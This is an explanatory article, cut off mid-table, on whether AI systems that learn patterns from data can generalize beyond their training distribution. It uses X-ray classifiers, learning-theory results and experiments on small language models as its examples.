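# Does AI pattern recognition work beyond the signals it was trained on?

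## What it means to call an AI system a pattern recognizer

In engineering, pattern recognition means using regularities in data to assign an output to an input. A spam filter assigns "spam" or "not spam" to an email, and a handwriting reader assigns a letter to a pen stroke. Engineers can write the rules by hand, but today they mostly use machine learning, which fits an adjustable program, called a model, to examples. Image classifiers, AI weather models, fraud detectors and the large language models behind chatbots all come from this kind of fitting, so people often call all of modern AI pattern recognition.

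Some people who call an AI system a pattern recognizer mean only that it works by using regularities found in its training data. Few researchers would dispute this descriptive claim. Others make the stronger limit claim, that such a system succeeds only where new inputs resemble its training data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, or an agency that issues flood warnings from an AI forecast, has good reason to care whether the limit claim is true.

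### How engineers fit and test a model

Suppose a hospital wants a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. It collects 100,000 X-rays, and radiologists label each one. The computer stores each X-ray, x, as a long list of pixel brightnesses. Its label, y, is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. The engineers set aside 10,000 of the X-rays and fit the model to the rest.

The model is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, of which there may be millions. For each film it outputs a probability of pneumonia, at first no better than a guess. A loss function ℓ scores each output against the radiologist's label, with a large penalty for a confident mistake. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss over the n training films small:

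(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The usual search procedure, gradient descent, computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the step many thousands of times. Developers train language models the same way, with a stretch of text as x and the next word or word fragment as y. They usually add later rounds of training that reward good answers.

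The model is then tested on the 10,000 held-out films. Suppose 500 of them show pneumonia and the model flags 450 of those. Its detection rate, or recall, is 90 percent. If it also flags 190 of the 9,500 films without pneumonia, its false-alarm rate is 2 percent.

The held-out films were not used in the fitting, so even this routine test shows success on new inputs. But they come from the same machines, the same kind of patients and the same radiologists as the training films. They are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same probability distribution P(x, y), and the score on them estimates how the model will do on further films from that source. The score does not guarantee how the model will do on out-of-distribution films, which come from other sources.

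### Why the descriptive claim does not imply the limit claim

Models that perform alike within the range of their training data can differ sharply outside it. Suppose we fit two models to pairs of numbers in which y = 2x, with x spread densely between 0 and 10. One is a straight line with adjustable slope and intercept. The other is a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the training example closest to the new input and copies its y value. The two models perform almost equally well on held-out points between 0 and 10. At x = 100, the line correctly gives 200, while the nearest-neighbour rule gives 20.

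Both models use regularities in their training data, so the descriptive claim is true of both, but the limit claim is true only of the nearest-neighbour rule. At x = 100 the line is extrapolating, which means predicting for values or combinations outside the range covered in training. It succeeds because the process that produced the numbers is also linear and does not change between 10 and 100. These conditions don't always hold. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to its load only up to a point, so a line fitted to light loads gives badly wrong predictions for heavy ones.

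The word "pattern" therefore doesn't specify what a model has learned. A fitted model may have learned the process that generates the data, or it may have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray film. Its scores on test data from the same distribution as the training data can look the same in either case.

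### Pearl on curve fitting

The best-known version of the descriptive claim comes from Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award, largely for his work on how machines can reason with probabilities. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that the achievements of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) amounted to fitting a curve to data. He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems, though people often repeat his description as a dismissal.

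In 2018, Pearl drew limits between three kinds of question, which he arranged in a "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is association, or P(y|x), such as how long people who smoke tend to live. The next is intervention, or P(y|do(x)), such as how long people would live if someone made them smoke. The top rung is counterfactuals, such as whether a particular smoker who is alert at 80 would be equally alert had he never smoked. Answering a question with data from a lower rung requires added assumptions. This mathematical result differs from the limit claim, since a purely associational model might still predict well in a new hospital. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) contrasts "data fitting", which looks for the basis of rational decisions in the data alone, with "data interpreting", which uses data to work out the processes that generated them. He comes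 closer to the limit claim in Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, where he says that a self-driving car with causal reasoning could adapt at once to a situation for which it has no data, which implies that a car without such reasoning could not.

ChatGPT led Pearl to revise part of this. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said he had not taken into account that training text itself contains causal information. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner killed by a firing squad would be alive if the first rifleman had not fired. After some prompting, it answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl graded the answer A+. He still maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model and would need the same prompting again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. "It won't generalize," he said.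 This is a claim about a limit, but in the interview he based it on his judgement of one 2023 program, not on a measurement.

In a later conversation with Peterman, *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl stood by the theorem but said that language models receive a different kind of input. In his account, they work from text in which human authors have already interpreted the world, rather than from bare observations, so the text includes information from the higher rungs. He proposed a test in which a system gets raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and can run experiments, but has no access to the internet articles, to see whether it can do the work of a scientist. He expects today's language models to fail.

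The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that a learner doesn't need components built specifically for causal reasoning, because a powerful enough learner can pick up causality from data that record actions and their outcomes or describe causes in words. The post argues from principle and offers no experiment. Pearl had changed his mind on this point less than the title suggests. He told Mackenzie that a program trained by playing chess can compare moves it has tried, but can't infer anything about moves it hasn't tried or work out the joint effect of two actions. Experiments can test these claims about extrapolation.

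### Chollet on skill and generalization

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, sorted generalization by degree in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Local generalization is the ability to handle new points from a known distribution after dense sampling of it, as when a classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the builders could not foresee. His example is a robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet wrote that machine learning had focused on local generalization since the 1950s, and that arguably no system in 2019 had achieved broad generalization.

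Chollet also explained that a high score alone doesn't show that a system can generalize. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task they know in advance. A good test of generalization therefore uses tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. He designed the ARC puzzles, now the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, to do this.

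In February 2024, Chollet wrote that language models work by "memorization and interpolation", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He said this works well for a known task that matches the training distribution, as long as the system doesn't have to adapt to novelty. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he uses the term pattern recognition for detecting similarity between measurable features, and distinguishes it from rule-based reasoning, which finds the same structure in things that look different. If the term is used this way, part of the limit on pattern recognition is true by definition, because anything a network did by rule would not count as pattern recognition.

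Chollet's supporting evidence soon became outdated. The Decoder's article reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0 percent on the second ARC benchmark and OpenAI's o3 scored 1 to 2 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported 24 percent for the best entry in the following public competition. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This claim is narrower than his 2024 remark, because pretraining is only the first stage of building a current model. The third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* presented the benchmark at its launch as a way to expose models' difficulty with novel situations.

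In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under a minimal setup common to all providers, and 99.9 percent under one that also uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working context. ARC Prize's post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call the model a general intelligence. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize went further in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describing a step change both in solving novel environments and in how efficiently the model learns to do so. This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2024 remark as he worded it. It is weaker evidence about how the model performs outside such games, because the games are deterministic and closed-ended, as ARC Prize points out, and some are public, so a developer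 can practise on games of the same kind.

Two other critics often cited in this debate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence. One can share that doubt without accepting the limit claim, since a system might handle many inputs unlike its training data and still fall well short of human intelligence.

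### Three forms of distribution shift

When hospital B uses the X-ray classifier that engineers trained at hospital A, its data may differ from the training data. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. The joint distribution of films x and diagnoses y can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and the standard forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Hospital B has older patients and takes many films at the bedside with portable machines, so its films look different. A patient with a given film is still as likely to have pneumonia as at A, but the classifier may fail on B's films because its training data included few like them.

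Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, pneumonia becomes more or less common but looks the same on film. Suppose 5 percent of A's films show pneumonia and, during a winter outbreak, 30 percent of B's do. Suppose also that a certain shadow is ten times as common on pneumonia films as on others. By Bayes' rule, a film with that shadow has a 34 percent chance of showing pneumonia at A and an 81 percent chance at B. A classifier that still uses A's figure at B will miss cases, but anyone who knows the two base rates can correct its output without retraining it.

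In concept shift, P(y|x) changes because the link between picture and diagnosis itself changes. For example, B's doctors might record pneumonia only after a laboratory test confirms it, so a film labelled 1 at A would be labelled 0 at B. Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the calculation shows, but only through the base rate. An experienced radiologist from A would make the same mistakes until someone explained the local rule. These failures are real and harmful, but they are poor evidence for the limit claim because neither the film nor the training data contained the information needed for the right answer. A real move between hospitals usually involves all three forms of shift.

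### Rare events, unprecedented events and anomalies

Rare events have few examples in the training data, and they cause trouble even without any shift. If a disease is present on one film in 10,000, a detector with the rates given earlier, 90 percent detection and 2 percent false alarms, finds 90 of the 100 true cases in a million films and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 220 is real.

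An unprecedented event may be new to one location or to the whole training set. Hospital B may never have seen a certain tropical lung infection, while the training archive holds hundreds of cases from clinics abroad. If the classifier recognizes B's first case because it trained on similar cases from elsewhere, that is transfer by analogy, which weather researchers call translocation. A disease that first appeared after the archive closed has no examples in it from any location. To recognize that disease, the classifier would have to extrapolate, or it would at least have to flag the case as unfamiliar.

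Anomaly detection is the task of raising that alarm. An anomaly is an observation that departs from what is normal for the data at hand, so the same film of a child's chest can be routine at a children's hospital and an anomaly at a clinic for veterans. An anomaly doesn't have to be dangerous or even medical. A film scanned back to front would also count.

### What would count for or against the limit claim

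Because the limit claim contains the word "only", a single clean counterexample refutes its strict form. But if critics can decide after each success that the input must have resembled something in the training data, no result can count against the claim. Testers therefore have to choose a measure of resemblance beforehand and know the training data well enough to apply it. This is very hard for a model trained on a large part of the internet, which is one reason researchers also study small models whose every training example they know.

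Given such a measure, a system counts against the limit claim if it is much more accurate than a copying method, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, on inputs outside the training range. Transfer by analogy does not count against the claim, since its defenders predict such transfer. Systems would support the claim if they scored well on held-out data but fell to the copying method's accuracy as inputs grew less familiar, on tasks where the available information is enough for a right answer. That pattern would have to recur across many kinds of model and training, because one failure may show only that one model learned the wrong regularity.

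Many real results will fall in between. If a classifier's detection rate drops from 90 percent at hospital A to 75 percent on hospital B's unfamiliar films, that disproves the claim that it works only on films like those it was trained on, but B's doctors would still be right to distrust it. No single counterexample can disprove the weaker claim that reliability tends to fall as inputs become less like the training data. Testing that claim means measuring how steeply reliability falls.

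## What theory proves about learning beyond the training data

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several results about how learning systems behave on inputs that were not in their training data, and people cite some of these results as proof of the limit claim. Each result rests on assumptions, so how well it applies to a real classifier or forecast depends on whether the task meets them.

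### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best known of these results is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. He proved that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, each has the lower error on as many possible problems as the other. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and we give every possible set of answers equal weight, every algorithm has an average error of one half on these inputs, the same as guessing.

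*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the no-free-lunch theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. The remaining pair has four possible answers. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the four makes both predictions right, two make one right, and one makes both wrong, so the average error is (0 + ½ + ½ + 1)/4 = ½. A learner that predicted the opposite of what the six known kinds suggested would have the same average error.

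This result comes from the equal weighting. If all four answers are equally likely whatever the first six bowls tasted like, those six carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis in which Rao and colleagues called such a world a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

In that universe, the X-ray classifier would do no better than chance on new films from the hospital that trained it. Neither would the nearest-neighbour rule, because a close resemblance between two films wouldn't make them more likely to share a diagnosis. The theorem therefore can't support the limit claim, which accepts that models succeed on new inputs that resemble their training data.

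Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution over problems a tool for proving things about other distributions. He never claimed that real problems are uniformly distributed. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. Critics sometimes miss his warning that it isn't enough to show that real problems are non-uniform, because they might be non-uniform in a way that hurts the chosen algorithm. One has to show that the algorithm fits the problems.

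Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that neural networks' preference for simple patterns fits real data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all possible data sets are incompressible: among strings of yes-or-no labels of a given length, at most one in 2⁹⁹ has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself. But Goldblum and colleagues were able to compress the labels of many real data sets, using trained networks as the compressor. They also found that networks favour simple patterns even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. They rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images, gave them to networks built for photographs, and could still prove that the networks would do better than chance on new rows. The language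 model GPT-3 gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probability than complicated ones, and untrained language models with random parameters also favoured simple sequences.

This helps explain why one kind of network can learn so many tasks. It doesn't guarantee that the simple rule a network finds will hold outside the range of its data, since relying on a hospital's stamp is also a simple rule.

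Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker form of the theorem that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly on some problem where another such algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to continue the data in one way rather than another. A network's behavior outside its training range depends on that bias.

### How ReLU networks continue beyond their data

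For one common type of network, researchers know the bias quite precisely. A ReLU network builds its output from units that return zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. With a single input x and one layer of such units, it computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each term in the sum is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping straight line on the other. So for any parameter values, the graph of f is a chain of straight segments, and it continues as a straight line past the outermost kink on either side.

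Keyulu Xu and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that when a very wide network with one layer of ReLU units is trained by gradient descent, its output approaches a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin. The deviation from that line shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In their experiments, the outputs became nearly straight soon after the inputs left the training range.

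Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples with x between -1 and 1, and fits them perfectly. At the edge, x = 1, the curve has height 1 and slope 2. An idealised network that continues at this slope predicts 1 + 2(x - 1). At x = 3 this gives 5, but the true value is 9. A real network would differ a little, because its slope near the edge depends on where the last kinks fall after training. The table compares the idealised network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the value at x = 1.

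| x | True value | Idealised ReLU network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 1 |

The network's error is (x - 1)², so it is small just outside the training range and grows quickly after that. The network does better than copying at all these points, which counts against the strict limit claim, but its answer at x = 10 is off by 81, which is too much to rely on.

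The outcome changes if the engineers build in a structure that fits the task. Suppose they keep the same training examples but give the network z = x² as its input instead of x. The examples now have z between 0 and 1, and the rule to learn is y = z, a straight line with slope 1. At x = 3, z is 9. The network still continues in a straight line, which now gives the correct answer, 9.

Xu and colleagues applied this idea to finding the shortest route through a road network. A standard method repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start by adding the length of a road to a neighbour's distance and taking the smallest total. If the architecture already takes the smallest total, the trained part has to learn only the addition, which is linear. Graph neural networks built this way gave good answers on larger graphs than those in training, while versions that summed over neighbours instead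 did not.

Built-in structure helps only when it matches the true rule. If that rule were y = x⁴, the network with input z would predict 17 at x = 3, but the correct value is 81. The engineers therefore need to know something about the task that the examples didn't give them. Xu's theorem also covers only a narrow class of networks. In the transformers behind today's chatbots, the attention layers multiply computed quantities by one another, so these models' predictions don't have to continue in straight lines.

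### Why nearly every new image lies outside the training data

It is easy to see where the training range ends when a model has one input, but much harder when the input is a million pixels. A common definition of that range uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with positive or zero weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

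Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun (2021) argued, in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, that new high-dimensional data almost never fall inside the hull. A simplified calculation shows why. For a film to be inside the hull, each pixel's brightness must lie between that pixel's minimum and maximum across the training films. With 90,000 training films, a new film has only a 2 in 90,001 chance of falling outside that range at a given pixel. But if each film has a million pixels that vary independently, the chance that it stays within range at every pixel is about one in four billion. Real pixels are not independent, which makes the true chance higher, but a film can stay within every pixel's range and still be outside the hull.

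Balestriero and colleagues defined interpolation as a new point falling inside the convex hull of the training points. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a geometric theorem shows that the number of training points needed to make interpolation likely grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions. They also found that the test images in standard collections fell outside the hull of the training images, both as raw pixels and in the more compact representations that trained networks compute.

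If "interpolation" has this meaning, the claim that deep learning only interpolates is false, because every useful image classifier works on images outside the hull. But this refutation shows little, because the nearest-neighbour rule also works outside the hull whenever the training set contains a similar film. A film can be outside the hull because of one unusually bright pixel and still look ordinary to any radiologist.

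People who say "only interpolation" usually mean something else, such as moving between examples along a lower-dimensional surface where realistic images lie. That may be reasonable, but they then have to specify the surface and how to measure distance on it. Any useful measure of similarity has to reflect the differences that matter for the task.

### A bound on error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a measure of this kind. They consider a classifier h trained on a source, such as hospital A, and used on a target, such as hospital B. H is the family of classifiers that training could have produced. Their bound is

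target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of A's films that h gets wrong. The divergence d compares the two hospitals' films without using any diagnoses. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the films at A and some share at B, and ½d is the largest difference between those shares over all pairs, a number between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the error at A plus the error at B of the best joint hypothesis, the single classifier in H for which that sum is lowest.

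The proof compares h with the best joint hypothesis, h*. At B, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at A. At A, they can disagree only on films that at least one of them gets wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose half the films at each hospital show pneumonia, so a coin toss is wrong 50 percent of the time. The classifier has a 4 percent error at A, the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs by at most 5 percentage points between the hospitals, and λ is 3 percent. The error at B is then at most 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 percent. This is a useful guarantee for B's doctors, and computing the first two terms requires no labels from B.

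Now suppose that hospital A stamps a mark on films from its pneumonia ward, while hospital B uses the same mark for routine check-ups. The family H contains one classifier that uses the lungs and another that uses the mark. They disagree on 1 percent of films at A and on 97 percent at B, so ½d is at least 96 percent. The bound is then at least 4 + 96 + 3 = 103 percent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 percent.

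The classifier's error at B may still be close to 4 percent if it learned to read lungs, but it will get nearly every film wrong if it learned to read the stamp. The bound has to cover both possibilities because it depends on the whole family H, not on what this classifier learned. It guarantees success when the divergence and λ are small, but a large divergence doesn't prove that the classifier will fail, so the bound doesn't support the limit claim.

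Under concept shift, no classifier does well at both hospitals, so λ is large however similar the films look. Estimating λ requires diagnoses from B, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to transfer a classifier.

The researchers tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using reviews of products such as books, DVDs and kitchenware, and then tested them on clothing reviews. To estimate the divergence between each product type and clothing, they trained another classifier to tell which of the two a review was about. Classifiers trained on more divergent products made more errors on clothing, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs, the divergence term alone was well above one half, so the bound gave no useful numerical limit on the error.

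Deep networks have the same problem. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found them all vacuous, meaning too high to rule anything out. Much of the looseness came from the terms for limited sample size, and combining the bounds with newer techniques tightened them greatly. A hospital can therefore use an estimate of the divergence as a warning sign, but it still has to test the classifier on its own labelled films.

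### When robustness requires a causal model

The adaptation bound concerns one move from a known source to a known target. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked what a system must have learned if it can cope with a very large set of changes.

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on causally related variables in its environment. A shift is an intervention that changes how some variable gets its value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must choose a policy whose expected score is within a small margin δ of the best possible. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent can do this for every such shift, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the score. The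 model becomes exact as δ falls to zero.

The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not influence the environmental variables that determine its score, which fits diagnosis better than treatment. The best decision must depend on how those variables are distributed, because if one decision were always best, the agent would never need to know anything else. Finally, the theorem excludes a negligible set of environments in which probabilities cancel out by coincidence.

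A small example shows how decisions can reveal causal knowledge. A program must answer "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a random patient, and scores a point when it is right. Suppose the patient population can shift so that any fraction q is exposed to a certain germ and the rest are completely protected from pneumonia. If exposure causes pneumonia with probability p, the share of patients who have it is qp, and the best answer changes to "pneumonia" when qp passes one half. If we see the program change its answer at q = 0.625, we can infer that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. This is P(pneumonia | do(exposure)), a quantity on the second rung of Pearl's ladder.

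This supports Pearl's view that causal knowledge matters for robustness, but it doesn't show that a pattern recognizer can't acquire that knowledge. The theorem covers any agent, however it learned, and places no limit on what a network can learn from experiments or text. It also doesn't require the system to contain a component that looks like a causal diagram. In practice, data from one unchanging hospital will usually be too little to prepare a system for every intervention, because different causal models can produce identical observations. A classifier that still works when moved to one more hospital has passed a much weaker test than handling every intervention, and may have no causal model.

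### When a system can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs

A system that can't classify an unfamiliar input correctly might still be able to flag it. Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their learner trains only on labelled examples from one distribution. It is then tested on a mixture of inputs from that distribution, which it must classify, and inputs from an unknown distribution, which it must mark as unfamiliar. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as we like to the lowest error its family of models allows, for every combination of distributions under consideration.

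If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can occur in any combination, no algorithm can learn to recognize the unfamiliar ones except in trivial cases. The difficulty is easiest to see when the two kinds of input overlap. For example, a certain shadow might appear on some X-rays of ordinary pneumonia and some of a new infection. The best response to the shadow is "pneumonia" in a region where the infection is very rare and "unfamiliar" in one where it is common. The training X-rays show only known diseases, so they are the same in both regions. No algorithm can learn from them which response is right, and more X-rays of the same kind wouldn't help.

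Fang and colleagues proved that even without the overlap, the task remains unlearnable, under mild technical conditions, when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of models has limited capacity. The learner has to draw a boundary around the familiar inputs without any examples from outside it, and with limited capacity it can't draw one tight enough for every case.

They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that the set of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the family of models can separate them in every possible way. Another is that only finitely many in-distribution sources can occur and, for each of them, a single model in the family is close to the best on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. These results rule out a detector for everything unfamiliar, but they allow detectors that work on a restricted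 range of anomalies and learners that also get some examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

### Dynamical systems that no single procedure can learn

In 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that researchers there and at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had found problems that even the most powerful AI can't reliably solve, however much data it gets. It said no algorithm can do better than 50/50 on them. The paper is in Nature Communications and appeared as a preprint two years earlier. The preprint, *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), proves a more specific result than the one announced.

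They study systems that change in steps according to an unknown rule, xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). The data are pairs of snapshots, each showing a state and the one that follows it. The algorithm's task is to find the spectrum of the Koopman operator, which describes how every measurable quantity of the system changes from one step to the next. It doesn't have to forecast the next state. The spectrum is roughly the full list of the system's rates of growth or decay and its frequencies of oscillation. For Arctic sea ice, it includes the yearly cycle of freezing and melting and a slow long-term decline.

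Colbrook and colleagues prove that for certain classes of system, no algorithm is guaranteed to close in on the right spectrum as its data grow. These classes include the smooth, reversible rules on the interval from 0 to 1, and the continuous, reversible, area-preserving rules on a disk, which resemble an idealised machine without friction. For any algorithm, they construct a system that keeps it from ever settling on the right answer, by altering the system's behaviour in ways that remain consistent with the data so far. Even an algorithm that uses randomness can't guarantee a probability of success above 50 percent. This limit applies to guarantees over the whole class, not to the success rate on a typical system, and an algorithm may still work perfectly well on many individual systems.

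The same paper also shows when learning is possible. If the system preserves volume and the researchers know in advance how abruptly F can vary, an algorithm can converge on the spectrum and bound its own error. With only one of these two assumptions, learning is still possible but needs two limits in succession. The algorithm must first take the number of snapshots to infinity for a fixed set of measured quantities, and only then enlarge the set. For continuous systems in general, learning needs three successive limits. There is no universal rule for how many snapshots are enough before enlarging the set, so a researcher with finite data can't be sure that the answer is close.

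Colbrook and colleagues applied their method, which knowledge of what makes learning fail had helped them design, to satellite records of Arctic sea ice. For monthly forecasts of which areas would be open water between 2012 and 2020, it was more accurate than the deep-learning system IceNet and the European weather centre's SEAS5 model at lead times beyond one month. The method trained in under a second on a laptop.

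The announcement also links the result to chatbots that make up facts, but the paper says only that its adversarial systems "may also shed light on" this behaviour, and it contains no theorem about language models. The impossibility holds however the snapshots are distributed, even if they come from every part of the system's range, so it doesn't depend on new inputs being unlike old ones. It is therefore a limit on learning from data, but not the one described in the limit claim.

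## Experiments on language models whose training data is known

Outsiders can't tell whether a test item is new to most commercial language models, because the developers don't publish the training data. A puzzle that looks new, or an altered version of a familiar one, may have a near copy on the web. Researchers who generate the training examples themselves can list everything the model has seen, choose which combinations to leave out, and say before the test how each item differs from the training set, but they have to use small models or artificial tasks. Other researchers control only the last stage of a larger model's training, or study models whose developers publish all the training data.

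### DataAlchemy

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, still works outside the training distribution. For their test environment, DataAlchemy, they generated all the training data for a set of small language models.

The inputs are short strings of letters. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each task names two operations to carry out in order. Given APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. The researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. They also fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the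 letter tasks. The table gives the share of solutions in which every step and the answer were right.

| Operations in the test | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation absent from training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations absent from training | 0% | 0% | 0% |

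The last two rows are weak evidence about the limit claim. The marker for F2 is an arbitrary symbol, and a learner that has never seen it, whether a model or a person, can't know that it means "move the first letter to the end".

The second row is more informative, because the training data did contain the information needed to answer correctly. In one version, the models trained on three combinations (F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice) and then had to apply F1 twice. They always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always got the final answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar path from training, F1 then F2. For APPL, that path gives CCYN, but the right answer is APPL, because F1 shifts each letter 13 places and two such shifts cancel out.

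The model fails here because it learned a shortcut. In those three training pairs, F2 always follows an initial F1, so a model can get every training example right without reading the second marker whenever the first is F1.

Models trained only on F1 then F2 gave the right answer to every F2-then-F1 task, but wrote the wrong intermediate string every time. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so the models could repeat the familiar steps and still reach the right answer. When the researchers replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, which made the order matter, the answers were all wrong too.

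The models also failed when the length of the strings or the number of operations changed. Models trained on four-letter strings solved none of the tasks with two, three, five or six letters, and often added or dropped letters to produce four-letter answers. The fine-tuned models, which had trained on tasks with two operations, failed on every task with one operation and on nearly every task with three.

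The researchers also added noise to the questions by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols. At a noise level of 5 percent, accuracy fell from 100 to 32 percent for LLaMA3-8B and to 10 percent for Qwen3-14B. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because deleting a letter or an operation marker can remove information needed for the answer.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound of the same general kind as the one by Ben-David and colleagues:

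test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term for limited sample size

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. If the test uses only pairs of operations that never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed B.

The experiments show that a larger model doesn't make up for a very narrow training set, at least up to 3 billion parameters. They provide much less evidence about large models with broad training. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B had broad training, but the researchers then fine-tuned them on one narrow format. Their failure on one-operation tasks suggests that they had learned to write two steps whatever the question. Small models quickly learned to handle the missing pair when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning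 examples used it. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the models need similar patterns in their training data. It also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed for the new pair.

### A formal definition of pattern matching

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines pattern matching in a way that lets researchers predict which new inputs a pattern matcher can handle. Other researchers often diagnose pattern matching only after a model has failed.

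Their simplest task works like a vending machine on which the customer presses three buttons. The first two buttons select a hidden shelf, and the third selects an item on that shelf. In symbols, the output is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ gives the shelf and f₂ gives the item. The learner sees only the buttons and the item. Suppose the machine behaves like this:

| Buttons | Item | In the training data? |
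|---|---|---|
| A B 1 | tea | yes |
| C D 1 | tea | yes |
| A B 2 | soup | yes |
| C D 2 | soup | yes |
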